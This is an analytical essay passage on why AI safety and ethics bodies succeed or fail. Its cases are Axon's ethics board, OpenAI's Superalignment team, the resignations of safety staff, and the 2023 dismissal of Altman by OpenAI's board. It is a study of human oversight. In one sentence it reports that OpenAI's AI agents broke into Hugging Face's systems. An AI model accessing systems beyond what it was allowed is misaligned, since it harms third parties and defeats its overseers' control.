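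Their earlier success with face recognition did not last. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could recognize faces. The board's former chair, Barry Friedman, told the Associated Press (in a story carried by the Sentinel Colorado) that he was concerned about the lack of public debate, testing and expert vetting. *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025) says that Axon paused in 2019 because the technology was not ready. A cynic would say that Axon followed the advice until the product was good enough to sell. The reversal is weaker evidence for that view than it appears, because a product that makes fewer mistakes also answers one of the objections to it.

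### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI's Superalignment team was a research team that could not judge or stop a release, so it was not quite a safety body in the sense used here. It is still relevant because the company promised it a budget, the kind of resource that matters most on the power view.

OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date to the problem over the next four years. The promise was smaller than it sounded because the company kept buying more computing power. If its total grew fivefold, 20% of the original amount would be only 4% of the new total.

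In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI broke up the team, less than a year after announcing it. Leike gave his reasons in posts on X: he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities, he believed it should spend much more effort preparing for the next generations of models, and his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. A member of the team told reporters that the company had often refused requests for even a fraction of the computing power it had promised. Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" spread furthest, and CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns* put it in its headline.

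OpenAI did not really argue with Leike. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then published a longer defense, saying that the company had raised awareness of the risks of advanced AI and laid the foundations for releasing it safely, and that it would continue its safety research. The company also said it was spreading the team's members across its other research groups. That can be a sensible way to organize research, but the members then have no separate budget to defend.

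Leike had a stake in this dispute and soon joined a competitor, Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). Still, the power view explains his account well. Computing power that went to the Superalignment team could not go to products, and the people who allocated it were responsible for the products.

Broken trust could also explain the refusals. Sutskever was on the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he voted for the dismissal. An executive who survives such a vote may be less willing to help the team of someone who voted against him. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know when the company began refusing the requests. If it was already refusing them in October 2023, the dismissal cannot be the original cause. Leike wrote that the difficulties had lasted for "the past few months", which fits either explanation.

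### Similar powers, different results

The power view predicts some things that the broken-trust view does not. Members who get along well should still lose when they oppose something profitable, as Axon's advisers did at first. Companies should accept advice that costs them little and reject advice that costs them a lot, regardless of who is friends with whom. And members should lose faith only after someone has overruled or ignored them. This was clearly the order of events at Axon, where the company went around its advisers while they were still working on their report.

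The prediction about cost does worse when we compare Google with Axon. Neither group could veto anything, and both companies were under pressure to make money. Axon's board asked the company to give up products it could have sold, and Smith himself says police agencies wanted face recognition in 2019. Google's council had asked for nothing. If cost decided the outcome, Google's council should have lasted longer, but it lasted nine days, while Axon's board lasted about three years.

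Relationships probably account for some of this difference. Axon's board had time to build a working relationship with the company. Google announced a group whose members did not all know who else was on it, and many Google employees would not accept them. Schuett and colleagues argue that an ethics board will often need a good relationship with the company's directors, because it usually cannot force them to act. They also mention ethics bodies that have survived inside profit-seeking companies, such as a review committee at Google DeepMind that played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Perhaps that committee never had to oppose anything very profitable. If so, profit pressure explains failures only when a body opposes something profitable, and it explains little about how bodies do the rest of their work.

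The side with the money does not always win, either. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) reports that Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School worry about the opposite danger. They compare the two AI companies with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, where a self-appointed group could put the company's social mission ahead of the wishes of its wealthy owner, Unilever. In their abstract, which LexBlog reproduces, they say this group harmed investors and achieved the opposite of its mission. People can dispute whether the group did more harm than good, and ice cream is a much smaller business than AI. But if Fried and Reiter are even roughly right, a small group with the necessary legal rights can cost a rich company a lot of money.

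Defenders of the power view could reply that Ben & Jerry's guardians had legal power, Axon's advisers had the power to embarrass the company, and Google's employees had the power to make trouble. This is all true, but it makes the view harder to test. If "power" means whatever the winning side turned out to have, power decides every outcome by definition. The view is useful only if we can use it to predict who will win. It works best for this when the stakes are high and one side plainly controls the budget, as with the Superalignment team. No one could have used it in March 2019 to predict that Google's council would be gone by the fifth of April.

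Each company also broke a promise. Google had said its council would serve throughout 2019, Axon had said it would consult its board, and OpenAI had said it would provide the computing power. None of the three groups could enforce the promise it had relied on. Axon's advisers said they had lost faith. So the outcome did depend on trust, but mostly on trust between each group and its company, and hardly at all on trust among the group's members.

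A group with little power needs more trust. If the Superalignment team had held its own contract for computing power, it would not have mattered much whether Leike believed Altman. Without one, the team depended on Altman keeping his word and had no good way to penalize him for breaking it. Lack of power explains why these promises could be broken with little consequence. But none of the three groups had any real power to begin with, so we cannot learn from their cases whether a body with power can keep working after its members stop trusting each other.

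## The view that losing trust can be oversight at work

Suppose the chief executive tells Ruth's committee that none of the testers objected to a release. Two weeks later, Daniel finds an email in which two of them objected strongly. The members now trust the chief executive less, so they ask for the raw test results instead of his summary. Losing trust has made the committee better at its job than it would be if everyone had agreed that he must have forgotten about the email.

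Overseers exist because people who do dangerous work can be mistaken or dishonest. If nothing the chief executive did could make the committee doubt him, outsiders would learn very little about the model from the committee's approval. People who hold this third view think trust should follow the evidence, and they don't value suspicion for its own sake. They think a friendly committee is more likely to trust someone for too long than to give up on him too early.

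### The danger of getting along

The psychologist Irving Janis made the classic case against harmony in his 1972 book *Victims of Groupthink*. Groupthink is when a close-knit group cares more about agreeing than about weighing the alternatives. In one of his examples, President Kennedy's advisers went along with a CIA plan to land about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and Cuban forces defeated them within three days. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, had objected in private memos but said little in the meetings. The president's brother Robert told him to stop pushing because the president had made up his mind.

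Janis thought many of the same people handled the Cuban missile crisis much better eighteen months later. Kennedy stayed away from some of the meetings, brought in outside experts and encouraged his advisers to challenge each other. So even Janis's own examples suggest that a group can overcome groupthink without its members coming to dislike or distrust each other, as long as they expect their claims to be questioned.

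The groupthink theory has weaknesses. Janis chose his cases knowing how they had ended, and experiments have not consistently found that close-knit groups make worse decisions. Roderick Kramer, who re-examined the Bay of Pigs in 1998 using newly declassified records, thought political calculation explained Kennedy's choice better than groupthink did. Teams with more trust also tended to perform better in the studies that de Jong and colleagues combined. But those studies measured how well teams did their own work, whereas a safety committee has to judge other people's work. Its members can get along well while approving whatever they are sent.

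*It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), by Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim, provides more direct evidence about directors who are too close to a chief executive. Hwang and Kim looked at the boards of the hundred largest American companies. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards were independent, but the figure fell to 62% when they also counted social ties, such as attending the same university or serving in the same branch of the military. The boards without these ties paid chief executives less, and their decisions to replace a chief executive depended more on the company's performance. The study did not examine safety, but a director who finds it awkward to cut a friend's bonus will probably also find it awkward to say that the friend misled her.

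### Why a chief executive may hide things from a strict board

The economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira argue in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) that a board friendly to management can be a better choice than a stricter, more independent one. A board both advises the chief executive and monitors him. If he tells the directors more, they give him better advice, but they also learn enough to monitor him more closely. An independent board monitors harder, so he may tell it less.

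A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows how this works. Four quantities matter:

- *V* is what the board's advice is worth to the chief executive if he tells the directors everything.
- *C* is what he loses if they overrule him.
- *s* is the chance that they overrule him if he stays silent.
- *d* is the chance that they overrule him if he tells them everything.

Telling them everything raises his chance of losing control from *s* to *d*, so he does it only if *V* is greater than (*d* − *s*) × *C*.

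Suppose the advice is worth 10 points to him and being overruled loses him 50. A strict board that knows little stops 10% of his risky plans, because it has no grounds to stop the others. If it knew everything, it would stop 50%. Telling it everything would therefore lose him another 40% of 50, or 20 points, which is more than the advice is worth, so he stays silent. A friendly board would stop 5% of the plans if it knew little and 20% if it knew everything. Telling this board everything would lose him only 7.5 points, so he does. The friendly board therefore stops 20% of his risky plans and the strict board 10%, even though the friendly board is more lenient about every plan it hears of.

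The result changes if the strict board can find things out by itself. Suppose it has a 60% chance of learning everything even if he says nothing, perhaps because the testers can phone a director. If he stays silent, the chance that it overrules him is now 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, or 34%. Telling the directors everything raises that by only 16 percentage points, to 50%. He loses 8 points from the increase, so he tells them.

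| Board | Overruled if silent | Overruled if he tells | Cost of telling | Value of advice | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10% | 50% | 20 | 10 | Stays silent |
| Friendly | 5% | 20% | 7.5 | 10 | Tells |
| Strict, with its own sources | 34% | 50% | 8 | 10 | Tells |

With these numbers, the strict board hears everything and stops half of the risky plans as long as it has a better-than-even chance of finding out by itself. If the chief executive loses another 20 points when he is caught hiding something, perhaps because the directors stop believing him about other things, a chance of just over 25% is enough. This is probably the best argument for withdrawing trust when the evidence warrants it. Punishing bad news teaches people to hide it, but a board can teach them to report it by punishing concealment instead. Directors can treat an honest report of a failed test kindly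 and still refuse to forgive someone for not reporting one.

This assumes that the chief executive knows things the board doesn't, values control, and can stay silent but not lie. It also assumes that he wants the board's advice, which is doubtful for a safety committee. An executive who just needs a signature may value the committee's advice at only 5 points, and he would then tell even the friendly board nothing, because 5 is less than 7.5. Adams and Ferreira were writing about ordinary companies, where the best board is the one that serves shareholders. Someone who worries about a dangerous release might accept much worse business advice in return for better monitoring.

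Large studies of American companies have generally found no systematic link between a board's independence and the company's performance. We should expect this if strictness has both benefits and drawbacks, though many other theories would predict it too. Adams and Ferreira also compare single boards with dual systems, in which one board manages the company and another supervises it. Splitting the jobs could in principle let an executive ask for advice from people who cannot overrule him.

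Overseers need staff and access to find things out independently. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, saw early signs that the company's non-profit was not overseeing it as closely as intended and might lack the staff and access to do so. The group admitted that much of the relevant information is not public. If the group is right, OpenAI's directors could become stricter and learn less as a result.

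### Staying to object, or leaving

An overseer who has lost trust must decide whether to object from inside or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A member can use voice by going over the chair's head, as four American nuclear commissioners did in 2011 when they wrote to the White House about their chairman. People listen more to a member who might leave, but she loses that leverage once she has left. Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, so the organization loses its best critics when it needs them.

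Axon halted its Taser drone only after its advisers resigned, so they achieved more by resigning than by objecting. But the advisers were outsiders with public reputations, and most safety staff are in a weaker position.

One of the most consequential exits in AI so far led to the founding of Anthropic. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left around the end of 2020 with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei has said the group believed that larger models would keep getting more capable, but that scale alone would not make them safe. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that they had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because they opposed selling AI, though he acknowledged arguments about how to do both. He thought it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better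 to leave with people you trust and build your own. OpenAI said at the time that it supported the move and that the group planned a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research.

Neither account mentions a lie or an ignored safety order. Amodei described the group members' trust in each other as at least as important as their distrust of anyone else. Their departure is therefore a mixed case for the third view, because people who leave over a difference in vision may not have caught anyone doing wrong.

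Their departure changed a great deal. Anthropic put an outside trust above its board and in 2023 published a policy that tied safety measures to what its models could do. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, although it might have done so anyway. But Anthropic, which was meant to focus less on products, also became one of OpenAI's main competitors, giving both companies another reason to hurry. People have also quit Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, left Anthropic in September 2026 and said that the two were "gambling with our lives".

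OpenAI lost both the people who left and the arguments they would have made inside the company. They included its head of research and several others who took safety seriously enough to start a company over it. OpenAI also lost a director in 2021, when Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, left the board. Later critics then had somewhere to go, so leaving became easier than staying to argue. By August 2024, Kokotajlo said that resignations had devastated the ranks of OpenAI's safety researchers, and Fortune (2024) named eight who had left besides Leike and Sutskever. Leike had raised his concerns internally long before he resigned, and his exit did not save his team, which OpenAI dissolved almost as soon as he and Sutskever had gone, as Lawfare describes.

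### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026, after three and a half years. He had led the safety team's transparency work and the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. He had also overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He could not stop a release himself, but people who had not seen the tests relied on those reports.

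Robinson explained his decision to leave OpenAI in an essay for The Atlantic. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as saying that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". He did not accuse them of lying to him. He objected that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error and then fixes them, which guarantees occasional failures, and that those failures grow as the systems become more capable. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Robinson wanted AI companies to have the layers of backup and slow planning of a nuclear plant, and said he had never met a colleague who had experience running a nuclear plant safely or making airplanes safe.

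OpenAI replied that it was doing much of what he wanted. Its spokesperson said it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was improving monitoring and working more with outside evaluators. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman had said in September that safety, not business pressure, must decide how fast the company moves. Some of OpenAI's actions supported these statements. In the week Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model called Astra because it had failed the company's own safety tests. It had also stopped training its most advanced models.

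These steps came before the essay, so Robinson's exit cannot have caused them. They might suggest that voice was starting to work, but Robinson was complaining about the company's habits, and a company can stop one launch and still be careless about the next. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that he wondered whether he should have stayed to push OpenAI to change its culture and the kind of people it hires. He wrote that everyone was too busy sprinting to consider big changes, and he concluded that much of the pressure for safety had to come from outside.

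His essay got attention, and he could now speak as a witness without risking his job. It is harder to find a change at OpenAI that followed from it. The company also lost someone who had overseen a dozen of these reports and knew what earlier ones had left out. On September 10, less than a month before he left, he was advertising for an editor to work on safety transparency.

Someone who leaves an AI company can later return to oversee it. Paul Christiano once led OpenAI's alignment work, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and later ran AI safety at a US government institute. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, according to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. He still speaks out. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argues as a private citizen that AI companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can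 secure their models and research secrets. He now also has a vote, which he probably could not have got by staying in his old job.

### Telling justified distrust from a quarrel

The main objection to the third view is that distrust feels much the same whether or not it is justified. Daniel may believe he has caught the chief executive in a lie when he is really still angry about last year's budget. Once he is suspicious, he will also read ambiguous emails in the worst way. Anyone could then use the view to excuse a feud with a colleague by calling it oversight.

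In a hypothetical group of 100 chief executives, 10 seriously mislead their boards. Each of the 100 has fallen out with someone, and that person calls him a liar in 9 of the 10 cases where he misleads the board, but also in 27 of the 90 where he is honest. Only 9 of these 36 accusations, or one in four, are right.

Directors can do better by asking for specific claims backed by documents. An accused person can respond to "on May 3 he told us that nobody objected, and here is the objection" but not to "he is dishonest." Robinson made both kinds of claim. Nobody can really check his claim that OpenAI's culture is broken. But according to 新智元's retelling of the essay, he also described a training run that staff stopped by hand two and a half hours after the monitoring system raised the alarm, and OpenAI's records should show whether that happened.

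Independent sources also help. If three directors all heard the same story from Daniel, they count as one source. Motives matter too, and some readers of Robinson's essay wanted departing staff to disclose how many shares they held and had sold, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Robinson had also hired a PR firm, though he said the decision to speak was his alone. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, Josh Marshall found him fairly believable because he had joined OpenAI skeptical of the catastrophic predictions common in AI safety circles. But Marshall thought anyone who works somewhere for three years absorbs some of its assumptions. A shareholding or a grudge is a reason to look for a second source, but it doesn't make the claim false.

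If the directors insist on a document and an independent second source, perhaps 6 of the 10 dishonest executives and 3 of the 90 honest ones still look guilty, so two-thirds of the accusations are now right.

Then the accused should get a chance to answer. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) shows why. The article relied on a Financial Times report. OpenAI later denied that it had disbanded the team, but did not dispute that senior staff in other teams were now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The editors added that they should have asked for comment before publishing. OpenAI's answer didn't refute the whole story, but it clarified what was in dispute. If answers like this clear two of the three honest executives and wrongly clear one of the six dishonest ones, five of the remaining six accusations are right.

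With these tests, the board now misses half of the dishonest executives. A chief executive who controls the documents can make the tests hard to pass, and one who hears of an accusation early can rally his allies. So it makes sense to require less proof for a mild response than for a drastic one. A one-in-four chance that an executive is misleading the committee seems like plenty of reason to ask for the raw test results, since an honest executive loses little if it does, but dismissing him on those odds would be reckless.

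Companies should meet the same standard when they stop trusting their safety staff. Around the time Robinson left, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust its work requires. Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist until July, agreed that researchers can't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but said the kind of information they had supposedly mishandled matters a great deal. OpenAI may have excellent evidence, but without that detail outsiders can't tell whether the company punished a leak or got rid of critics.

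## Why the OpenAI board lost in November 2023

In 2023 several of OpenAI's directors stopped believing their chief executive, Sam Altman. They were in a much stronger position than Google's council or Axon's advisers. A non-profit board controlled the company, investors had no vote on it, and a majority of directors could remove another director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. On November 17, four of the six directors used these powers to dismiss Altman. Four days later the board agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

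Much of the evidence is sworn testimony from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company and Altman. Lawyers questioned the main witnesses in 2025, and a jury heard the case in 2026. Most witnesses had something to gain or lose. Altman was defending his job, and the directors who dismissed him were defending a decision that had cost most of them their seats. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who voted for the dismissal, now runs a competing AI company, but he also testified that his OpenAI stake was worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His testimony embarrassed a company he had a strong financial reason to protect, so it probably deserves more weight than most.

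### From nine directors to six

The board began 2023 with nine members. Three left that year: the investor Reid Hoffman, the former congressman Will Hurd, and Shivon Zilis, who works for Musk's company Neuralink. OpenAI did not fill their seats, so six directors remained. Altman, Sutskever, and Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and chaired the board, worked at the company. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

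Dismissing Altman would have taken five votes on a board of nine, but once the board shrank to six it took four, the number Sutskever and the independent directors had together. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened when directors left. He would not call this planning, because removing Altman had not seemed feasible until then.

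The four directors who dismissed Altman were not close. Sutskever saw little of Toner or McCauley in 2023, and that October he and Altman discussed asking Toner to leave the board, an idea Sutskever supported at one point. Toner had published an article that one of OpenAI's lawyers described as critical of the company, though Sutskever mainly remembered it praising Anthropic. He thought publishing it was "a strange thing for her to do" and close to obviously inappropriate for a director. Weeks later, he and Toner both signed Altman's dismissal. This account is Sutskever's alone, and he had forgotten many of the details.

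If Toner had left, Altman's critics would still have outnumbered Altman and Brockman three to two. But if a friend of Altman had then taken her seat, the board would have split three to three. The four critics, including Toner, may have hurried partly because they could not count on keeping their majority.

### The case against Altman

The independent directors also had complaints. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Zilis, then still a director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that the company released ChatGPT without telling it (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). McCauley had joined the board believing that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors, but that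 structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the directors informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

The complaints about Altman are mostly about candour. Toner said there was no single cause. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her as describing "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

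Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had been unhappy for longer. In September 2022 she sent Altman a list of complaints about constant panic and shifting priorities, and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly so that she would not hear them from others. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes this list and the large amount of material that Murati reportedly later gave Sutskever. Isaac (2024) reported that she also took her concerns to the board in the weeks before the dismissal.

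The independent directors asked Sutskever for screenshots to support his claims, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He also wrote a memo criticizing Brockman.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and so did much of the rest of the memo. For example, Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, a start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. According to Sutskever's deposition transcript, he heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't ask Brockman about a damaging claim concerning Brockman's earlier career, or talk to several people who could have confirmed or denied other parts of the memo. He said this had not occurred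 to him because he "fully believed" what Murati told him. He has since come to think that secondhand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation".

If Murati had misjudged Altman, she could have misjudged him in most of the incidents at once, so the 52 pages of screenshots are weaker evidence than their length suggests. The directors' own experience therefore matters a great deal. The best-supported complaint is that Altman did not keep the board informed, which Toner, McCauley and Zilis all described from their time as directors. Murati also stood by much of her account under oath. She testified that Altman had told different people opposite things and had sometimes deceived her, including, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*, about whether a new model could skip a safety review. The stories about his earlier jobs have much weaker support.

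### Secrecy and a brief explanation

By the time Sutskever sent the memo about Altman, he and the three independent directors were a faction. He sent it only to them, in a disappearing email, because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman, if he learned of the discussions about removing him, would "find a way to make them disappear".

Some secrecy was reasonable. Directors need to be able to discuss dismissing a chief executive without him present, and Altman might have used a warning to save his job. But secrecy also made it harder for the board to question witnesses or hear Altman's answers, and it prevented the board from preparing the people whose cooperation it would need.

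On November 16 the four signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field. They told Altman on a video call the next day, minutes before the dismissal took effect. They also removed Brockman from the board. Their public statement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities", as Fortune (2023) reported. They gave no examples.

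Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, got no advance notice. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he then asked directors which incidents had prompted the phrase about candour but could not find out. Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial* quotes his testimony that the phrase alone "just didn't sort of suffice". He called the board's handling "amateur city".

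The directors may have said so little because publishing details would probably have revealed that their best evidence came from Murati, who was now running the company. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had mattered.

### Four days in November

Sutskever had not expected OpenAI's employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal. Brockman quit within hours, and three senior researchers followed him. McCauley said the directors heard reports that Brockman and Altman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". The dismissal also put a planned sale of employees' shares in doubt.

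By Saturday, Nadella had lawyers preparing a new company to house OpenAI's staff, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. He said he did not want the staff to start their own company or join other employers. Microsoft was protecting its investment, but its preparations also soon allowed OpenAI's employees to threaten to leave without risking unemployment.

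The four directors disagreed about what to do next. Sutskever recalled a weekend call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies and putting Anthropic in charge. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but the other directors were much more open to it. He did not know which side had suggested the merger, and the talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Sutskever also described a meeting at which OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that it would be consistent. OpenAI's mission was to make advanced AI benefit humanity, and a company can become so dangerous that closing it is the best way to serve such a mission. Sutskever accepted that this could happen in extreme circumstances, but he thought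 OpenAI was nowhere near that point.

The board also negotiated with Altman over the weekend, but on Sunday it chose Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch, to replace Murati. The directors announced that they stood by their decision to fire Altman and that his lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Murati told Nadella that she would not put her name on what seems to have been this statement.

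She was by then exchanging messages with Altman, 78 in 14 hours. At about 2:30 on Monday morning he asked whether things were going in a good or a bad direction. "Directionally very bad," she answered. She told him that the directors had walked her through all their reasons he could not be chief executive, and that she hoped Nadella could help undo the decision. So at least one person outside the board had heard its reasons at length and still wanted the dismissal reversed.

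On Monday, employees sent the board a letter threatening to join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Soon 745 of about 770 employees had signed it, and Field puts the eventual number above 750. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, although the letter was partly a protest against his vote.

Murati may not have changed her mind when she signed the letter. She testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, had pressed the directors to justify the dismissal more fully, and was afraid of the company "completely blowing up". An executive can complain to a board hoping it will restrain her boss, then be horrified when it dismisses him. Toner was less forgiving, and said Murati was waiting to see which side would win without realizing that her own choice would decide it.

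Sutskever changed sides, but his opinion of Altman stayed the same. In 2026 he confirmed what he had written in the memo. He called his reversal a "Hail Mary" to stop the company from being destroyed, according to the Observer, and denied having worried about his shares.

On Tuesday, Altman and Microsoft's executives texted about who should sit on the new board. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes the exchange, which became evidence at the trial. Nadella objected to two candidates who had ties to Microsoft's competitors. Altman proposed the technology executive Bret Taylor, the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Microsoft's president worried that Summers was too "mercurial", but these three became the new board.

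Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the directors could have ignored it. Legally they could, because Microsoft had no vote. But Altman, whom the board had just dismissed, was asking OpenAI's largest investor to approve the people who would oversee him. None of the people Nadella himself suggested had a background in safety. When a lawyer asked him why, he said he did not think safety was the problem and wanted a board mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up". Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she was worried because the new directors lacked the old ones' safety experience.

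### What the outside review found

Altman agreed to an investigation as part of the deal for his return. Taylor and Summers oversaw it and hired the law firm WilmerHale, according to OpenAI (2023). Both men owed their seats to the same deal, which is a reason for caution about their independence, though Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt it. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

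OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. It also found that the board's public statement had given its reasons accurately. It concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry, and had not given Altman a chance to respond. They expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize OpenAI.

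That last finding is weaker than it sounds. Many things, such as poor judgment or a failure to keep directors informed, allow a board to dismiss a chief executive without requiring it to. The finding means that the directors had a choice, and people can accept it whether or not they think the directors chose well.

Safety was probably part of why the directors' loss of trust in Altman mattered, although it did not start the dispute. They did not dismiss him because they had found a dangerous model, but the trial testimony included complaints about what he had told people about the company's safety processes. A board that learns about safety mainly from the chief executive cannot oversee it well once it stops believing him, even if every product is safe.

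OpenAI did not publish the report itself (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024), and according to The New Yorker no written report ever came out. The summary does not describe the individual incidents or include a judgment on whether Altman had lied in any of them. Readers therefore learned that trust had broken down, which the old board had already announced, but could not tell who was more to blame.

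### Altman's defence and the verdict

In court in May 2026, Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and rejected testimony that he was dishonest. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he said he had not been trying to deceive the board, spoke of "misunderstandings" and criticized how the directors had removed him. He also said he was unaware of some specific accusations. That he was unaware of them in 2023 is at least plausible, since the board dismissed him without first putting its concerns to him.

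Altman's defense and the directors' complaints can both be partly true. A busy chief executive may forget to tell his board about a product launch without meaning to deceive anyone. Whether the omission was deliberate matters less for oversight than for Altman's reputation, because the directors are uninformed either way. But it affects the remedy, since a forgetful executive might only need a rule about what he has to report.

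The verdict in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman. On May 18, nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their advisory verdict. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) explains that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits and never reached the allegations. Even if they had, they would have been deciding whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, which is a separate question from Altman's dismissal.

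Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact on substantial evidence.

### Why the board acted and why its decision did not hold

Broken trust is a good explanation for why the board fired Altman. WilmerHale and the former directors agree on this, though they disagree about how much safety had to do with it. Profit explains much less, because the directors did not act for money, and nothing in WilmerHale's review or the directors' testimony indicates that investors wanted Altman gone.

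A personal quarrel between Sutskever and Altman cannot explain why McCauley and Toner had doubts of their own, or why Zilis was concerned before she left the board. Some people at Microsoft did see the dispute as personal. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend that Sutskever "had been increasingly at odds with his boss" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*). Sutskever did have grievances against Altman, who had reduced his role that October. He also complained in the memo that Altman had told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run.

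The third view, that losing trust can be part of how oversight works, is therefore a fairly good description of the directors' decision to act. They had specific incidents and documents, and some independent evidence, though less than the memo's length suggested. They gave Altman no chance to respond. Their evidence was easily strong enough to justify an investigation, but probably too untested to justify dismissing him with a few minutes' notice.

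The decision failed because the people who had to carry it out refused. The power view explains this much better than the view that quarrels inside a body disable it. The board kept its legal authority throughout, and even after Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could have outvoted him three to one. The board gave in while it still had a majority, so quarrels had not taken away its ability to decide. It could have stayed in office and overseen an almost empty company while Altman and his staff built AI at Microsoft, outside the board's control.

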